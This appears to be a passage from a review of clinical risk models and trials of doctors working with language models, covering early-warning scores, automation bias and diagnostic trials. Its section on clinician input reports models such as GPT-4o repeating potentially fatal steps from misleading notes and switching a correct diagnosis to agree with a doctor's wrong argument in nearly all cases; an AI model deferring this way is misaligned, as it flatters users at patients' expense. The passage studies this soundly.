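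The researchers then estimated how many more patients would be correctly identified after accounting for false alarms. They used net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly flagged minus the share falsely flagged, with false alarms weighted by p/(1 − p), where p is the risk at which the hospital would act. At 10%, the weight is one-ninth, which corresponds to the limit of nine false alarms per true alarm that Van Calster and colleagues describe. The researchers also reweighted the data to adjust for treatment, because a flagged patient whom doctors save would otherwise look like a false alarm.

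| Patients | Extra correct identifications per 10,000, XGBoost compared with NEWS |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 |
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 |

The overall gain looks small partly because very few patients die on any given day, which leaves little for any score to add. Over the five years of the study, it would come to about 400 more patients correctly identified, though identifying a patient does not guarantee saving them. Among patients with a high NEWS, the gain is about one in 128, which suggests using NEWS for everyone and the trained model as a second check on the patients NEWS flags. For low-risk patients, a reduced NEWS without blood pressure and temperature did almost as well as the full score and would save nurses about three minutes per patient. In the high-risk group it lost 60.2 identifications per 10,000, so hospitals could drop those two measurements only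 for stable patients.

### Critical values that trained models miss

A model with a good AUROC may still respond poorly to extreme values. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They trained several kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, using 21,139 intensive care stays in Boston and 30,681 from other American hospitals. With doctors' guidance, they then constructed test patients with dangerously abnormal vital signs or readings that got steadily worse.

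The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these cases. TechTarget reports that some models gave no alert for a very low breathing rate or very low blood sugar, and that they overestimated the risk of moderate injuries and underestimated the risk of severe ones. Ordinary test sets would not reveal these failures because they contain few patients with such values. Only 13% of the patients in the Boston data died, so a model can score well by predicting the common cases correctly.

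Treatment may also have affected what the models learned. Intensive care staff correct low blood sugar within minutes, so most of the patients who had it in the training data probably survived. A model can correctly learn from this that low blood sugar seldom precedes death in a hospital that treats it. An alert based on that prediction would be dangerous, because a nurse who relied on it might not give the sugar. Some of the 66% may therefore reflect a mismatch between predicting death and deciding who needs help, since a constructed patient with one critical reading and otherwise normal values may have a low risk of dying if treated.

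Pias and colleagues conclude that patient data alone is not enough. They want doctors to help design tests for critical conditions before a model reaches patients, and they want developers to build basic medical knowledge into the models. They leave open how to build in that knowledge. One possibility is HACHI's rule that every weight must have the expected sign. A simpler one is to run a few fixed rules beside the model. For example, NEWS gives the maximum points for a breathing rate of eight or lower, however few such patients a dataset contains, and a hospital could keep that rule whatever its trained model predicts.

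### Crediting the model, the features or the response

An accurate risk score may not change care. In the MARS-ED trial, emergency doctors received a machine-learning estimate of a patient's risk of dying but were not required to act on it. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the estimate had an AUROC of 0.84 and was at least as accurate as clinicians' intuition. Treatment plans changed for one of the 644 patients in the group with the score, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were about the same in both groups. The clinicians who rated the score said it added little.

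A Welsh hospital provides the opposite case, a strong response with hardly any model. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes a system that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. After its introduction, notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The relative reduction of about 20% is similar to those reported for TREWS and COMPOSER, though the study has the same weakness as any before-and-after comparison.

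The choice of features may explain the benefit seen in a large randomised trial that NEJM Journal Watch describes. The researchers randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system based on nurses' documentation. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses tend to check more often on a patient who worries them, and their records can show this before the vital signs change. Like the antibiotic orders in the first Epic model, these entries reflect what a clinician already suspects, but here the alert could pass on a nurse's concern to doctors who did not yet share it. The trial is strong evidence that the intervention as a whole works, but it can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of how staff responded.

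Randomised evidence for sepsis alerts is more limited. In a Thai trial that the 2025 review describes, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster treatment could plausibly reduce deaths, but it is a much weaker result than a difference in survival.

The 2026 commentary attributes much of TREWS's advantage over the first Epic model to the clinicians who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support. To isolate the model's contribution, a hospital would have to randomise wards to alerts from either NEWS or a trained model, with the same response team and instructions for both. None of these studies did that. If the New Jersey alerts did reduce deaths, they did so with an index that ranked patients less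 accurately than NEWS in Edelson's comparison, so the same calls triggered by NEWS might have worked just as well.

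## Trials of doctors working with a language model

In the alert studies, clinicians received a risk score and decided what to do about it. A language model can also suggest diagnoses, give reasons for them and reply when a doctor disagrees. In trials on written cases, doctors usually did better with a model than without one, but rarely better than the model alone. A large trial in Kenyan clinics found no significant benefit to patients. Doctors can also accept a model's wrong advice, and models can repeat doctors' mistakes.

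### The first trials

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. This loss tended to occur when the AI alone outperformed the person.

A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and randomly assigned half of the doctors to use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders marked the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so doctors who copied its answers would have scored far higher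 than those who worked with it.

In a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made testing and treatment decisions in five cases presented in stages. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

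### Should the doctor or the model go first?

Some of the researchers behind the 2024 trial thought the doctors had lacked a good way to use the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for GPT-4 to work through a case with a doctor in set steps. The doctor and the model each analyse the case. The model then produces a table showing where they agree and disagree, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and the doctor can question the model before answering.

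The 70 doctors worked on the same six cases as in the earlier trial. One group saw the model's analysis first. Doctors in the other group answered with their usual resources, pasted their answers into the system, and could then revise them.

| Condition | Answers graded | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 146 | 75% |
| Model as second opinion | 146 | 82% |
| Model as first opinion | 108 | 85% |
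| Model alone | 30 | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the model alone, which seems to be its median score (89.5%), while the other groups' figures are averages. The difference between the model alone and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but 30 answers are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The trial had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the model's, so some of their seven-point gain may come from a second look at the case. The first-opinion group's gain doesn't have this problem because it comes from comparing two groups of doctors. Everett and colleagues credit their design for doing better than the 2024 trial, but the doctors' experience with generative AI could also explain the difference. About 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in this one.

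The order made little difference to the total score. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher. The second opinion raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases, left it unchanged in 83 and lowered it in 12.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared having doctors review a model's answer afterwards with giving them access to it throughout. The system, PULSE, is a language model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on medical data. It proposes diagnoses in several independent rounds, picks the most consistent ones, searches the medical literature for evidence and then revises its list. The test used 82 published cases of uncommon hormonal and metabolic diseases.

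| Who made the diagnosis | Main diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57.3% |
| One senior specialist, unaided | 65.9% |
| Junior specialists, unaided | 34.6% |
| Residents, unaided | 23.4% |
| Five junior specialists who reviewed PULSE's answer afterwards | 47.6% to 56.1% |
| Three junior specialists who used PULSE throughout | 45.1% to 59.8% |
| Three residents who used PULSE throughout | 48.8% to 62.2% |

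The reviewers' final answers were closer to PULSE's than those of the doctors who used it throughout, although forming an opinion first might be expected to keep a doctor independent. The correlation with PULSE's answers was 0.72 to 0.88 for the reviewers and 0.29 to 0.75 for the other group. None of the reviewers did better than PULSE alone. Among the doctors who used it throughout, the best resident got 51 cases right, four more than PULSE, but others did considerably worse than PULSE. The study can't show which order is better because it had so few doctors and only one of the groups included residents.

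A randomised trial of 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, also suggests that the least experienced gain the most. Students with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of inflammatory blood vessel disease, 85% of the assisted students and none of the others were right.

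### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Written cases already contain the relevant facts, but a clinician has to collect them from a patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model during ordinary consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the system and followed 9,691 patients.

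The system, built on GPT-4o, read what the officer typed into the record and returned a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer got this without asking and could ignore it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the system and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the result because the two groups of officers were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 assisted ones, while another supplied 24 control patients and 329 assisted ones. The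 adjustment is reasonable, but a small benefit that appears only after adjustment needs confirmation. The system's group also lost more patients to follow-up, 61 against 29, and this difference could affect the result because each group had only about 100 failures.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is still possible. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the system and 17 without, too few to assess rare harms.

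Expert reviewers rated the assisted officers' notes higher. The odds that a note contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and completeness and treatment plans showed similar gains. Some of the improvement may come from the model's own writing, because officers could copy its suggestions into the record. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents.

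The officers often disregarded good advice. Six family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4%.

The potential for improvement had looked large in a comparison of written answers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared Kenyan doctors' answers to 507 questions from nurses with those of five language models. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each answer rated the models higher in nine of 11 areas. For expert knowledge, the models scored at least 4.25 out of 5 and the doctors 2.76, though more than half of these doctors had less than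 a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand. A better answer can change a patient's outcome only if the officer acts on it and the patient would otherwise have done badly. In the trial, 98% of the control patients had no treatment failure, which left little to improve.

### When doctors accept wrong advice

Ignoring a model's good advice loses its benefit, but automation bias can leave a patient worse off than having no model. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that tested this. Clinicians received advice on written cases from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, and their diagnoses became less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's predictions did not solve the problem. An explanation can show what influenced a prediction, but a clinician still has to recognise that the influence was bad.

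Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on medical questions, first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the model corrected almost five answers for each one it made wrong. The study also tested the effect of adding a supporting citation to the advice.

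| | Without a supporting citation | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted the model's wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The citations made doctors more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right. Accuracy rose by 43 points when the model was right and the doctor wrong, and fell by 57 points in the reverse case. On these figures, citations improve accuracy overall only if the first case is at least 1.3 times as common as the second. That is likely when the model is much better than the doctor, but unlikely when a specialist uses a model of similar ability. The doctors themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so those already inclined to agree may have been more likely to say it did.

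Counting every doctor who agreed with an incorrect AI diagnosis overstates automation bias, because some would have made the same mistake unaided. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an image model in which each pathologist read slides both with and without the AI, making it possible to identify those cases. The AI displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist was correct without the AI and wrong with it.

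The AI corrected 477 diagnoses and misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 readings. The harm was rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. Only about 38 of its 120 wrong predictions could have misled a pathologist who would otherwise have been right, and 12 of those, nearly a third, did. A less accurate model, or the same model at a hospital with different patients, would give pathologists many more chances to be misled.

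Doctors' own confidence is not a reliable sign of whether a model has improved or worsened their decisions. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that combined a trained model's risk estimates with a language model's recommendations. The clinicians found the work less demanding and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Junior clinicians used the system to organise their analysis, while senior ones spent more time checking it against the data. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, about 96% of the doctors said the model's recommendations had increased their confidence, including in the group where the model lowered some scores.

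### When a doctor's mistake pulls the model along

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. In the second-opinion group of Everett and colleagues' trial, the model received the doctor's answers in the same message as the case and was told to ignore them in its own analysis. A sample of transcripts suggests that it did not ignore them, since all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first.

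*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinicians' notes affect language models' recommendations on 61 difficult published cases. The study used eight models in 21 versions with different amounts of reasoning, and ran every case 20 times. In the first condition, the models saw only the case. In the second, they also saw an expert's notes, which listed the correct diagnosis among others. In the third, they instead saw notes that a less experienced clinician might plausibly have written, which omitted the correct diagnosis and included some harmful next steps. The doctors were simulated, so the study doesn't measure how often real doctors write such notes.

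With the expert's notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain must be copying, because the notes contained the answer. With the misleading notes, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points with it, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

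The harmful next steps are more worrying. Clinicians graded each one by how badly it could hurt the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and the highest-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. A doctor normally sees a single run, so the risk in any one consultation is lower than these percentages. Averaged over the models, 32% of the potentially fatal steps appeared at least once, but only 5% appeared in more than half the runs.

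That difference suggests running the model several times and keeping only the steps that most runs recommend, as a safeguard. This filter retained about 73% of the expert's helpful steps. It worked poorly for GPT-4o, which repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

A simpler safeguard was to tell the model that the doctor was unsure, with a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". This recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and most of it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models still benefited from the expert's notes, so a hospital could add the sentence to every prompt. This matters because the doctors most in need of correction may not know that they should be unsure. However, the sentence didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps at least once.

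Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated doctor argue with the model about its chosen diagnosis.

| Model | Model was wrong, doctor argued for the right diagnosis: model switched | Model was right, doctor argued for a plausible wrong one: model switched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

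GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with a doctor about equally often whether the doctor was right or wrong, so its agreement is very weak evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer about four times as often for correct arguments as for incorrect ones, so its agreement is better evidence, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, and a hospital would have to repeat the test on the version it uses.

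Lam and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The best, OpenAI's o1, also improved the diagnoses of resident doctors who saw its list. Giving a model one resident's list of diagnoses sometimes improved its performance and sometimes worsened it, but giving it a list pooled from several residents consistently helped. A pooled list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis and gives less weight to any one person's mistake, though here too the models may partly have been copying the residents' answers.

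Whichever of the doctor and the model answers first can sway the other. Software could prevent this by having the model analyse the record before the doctor types anything and hiding the result until the doctor has written down a view. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answers is a weaker safeguard, because they are still part of its input.

### When two opinions are better than one

Whether a doctor and a model do better together depends on how often they disagree and which is right when they do. Suppose both judge whether each of 100 patients has a disease, and the doctor is correct for 75 patients and the model for 85.

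| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 65 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 5 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 30 patients and are both right for 65 others. The model is right in 20 of the disagreements, so the doctor could match its total of 85 by always accepting its answer, and must choose correctly in more than 20 to beat it. Choosing correctly every time would bring the pair's total to 95. Tossing a coin would bring it to 65 + 15 = 80 on average, halfway between the totals the doctor and the model reach alone.

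The rates from the citation study show how hard this is. Without supporting citations, the doctor would adopt 34% of the 20 correct suggestions and resist 92% of the ten wrong ones, for a total of 65 + 6.8 + 9.2 = 81. With citations, the doctor would adopt 77% of the correct suggestions and resist 35% of the wrong ones, for a total of 65 + 15.4 + 3.5, or about 84. Both totals are well above the doctor's 75 and slightly below the model's 85, much like the trial results.

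If the same doctor and model instead made mostly the same mistakes, both might be right about 74 patients, only the doctor about one, and only the model about 11. A doctor who always knew when to overrule the model would then get 86 answers right, one more than the model alone, and each time the doctor wrongly overruled it, the total would fall. Training doctors to use the model better could add almost nothing beyond teaching them to accept its answers.

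In some trials, doctors who saw a model's advice scored about halfway between their unaided score and the model's, as they would if they chose between the two answers by coin toss. In the second-opinion group of Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved from 75% to 82%, close to the 81% that is halfway to the model's 87%. Chen and colleagues had 23 doctors judge 1,287 patients, of whom 371 had a rare disease, first alone and then with advice from RareLens, a system that combines the outputs of several language models. The doctors recognised 37% of the rare diseases alone and 57% with advice, almost exactly halfway to the 78% that RareLens recognised.

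The gap widened when Chen and colleagues measured a whole course of care, counting a patient with a rare disease as a success only if the first suspicion, diagnosis, treatment and prognosis were all correct. RareLens alone succeeded with 21.3% of these patients, doctors using it with 10.0% and unaided doctors with 0.8%. The advice did far more good than harm, correcting about half of the doctors' errors in the initial screening and making 7% of their correct answers wrong. It would have helped more if the doctors had accepted more of it.

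Someone has to decide whether to trust the doctor or the model for a particular patient, and the model's stated confidence may not help. In the kidney injury study by Dasula and colleagues, passing a trained model's least confident cases to a language model did not improve results.

### Testing whether clinicians know something the algorithm does not

Comparing the average accuracy of a doctor and a model doesn't show whether the doctor has anything to add. In the first version of the example, the doctor is ten points less accurate than the model but is right about ten patients whom the model gets wrong. The doctor might have guessed luckily on those patients, or might have seen something that the model's inputs leave out, such as how ill a patient looks.

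*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposed a way to distinguish these explanations. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical, or nearly so, so the algorithm can't tell them apart. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the recorded data, it shouldn't matter which patient in a pair received which of the doctor's two predictions. The test swaps the predictions within randomly chosen pairs, measures how well the shuffled predictions match the outcomes, and repeats this many times. If the real predictions match the outcomes better than almost all of the shuffled ones, the doctor must be using information that is not in the data.

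Suppose that in 20 pairs the doctor predicted a serious bleed for only one patient, and exactly one patient had one. A doctor with no extra information would pick the right patient in about ten pairs. A doctor who was guessing would be right in 16 or more pairs only about 0.6% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of extra knowledge.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help make this decision. It adds up points for blood pressure, blood tests and a few other findings. The researchers found strong evidence that the doctors used information the score does not contain, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have relied on the score alone and lost that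 additional information.

The test can show that doctors have extra knowledge but not which patients it concerns, so a hospital can't use it to decide when doctors should overrule the algorithm. Paired patients are rarely identical, and a doctor's response to a small recorded difference between them may be counted as extra knowledge. The doctors' decisions can also affect the outcomes. Patients are more likely to receive a transfusion in hospital than at home, so an outcome that counts transfusions would make the decision to admit look better informed than it was.
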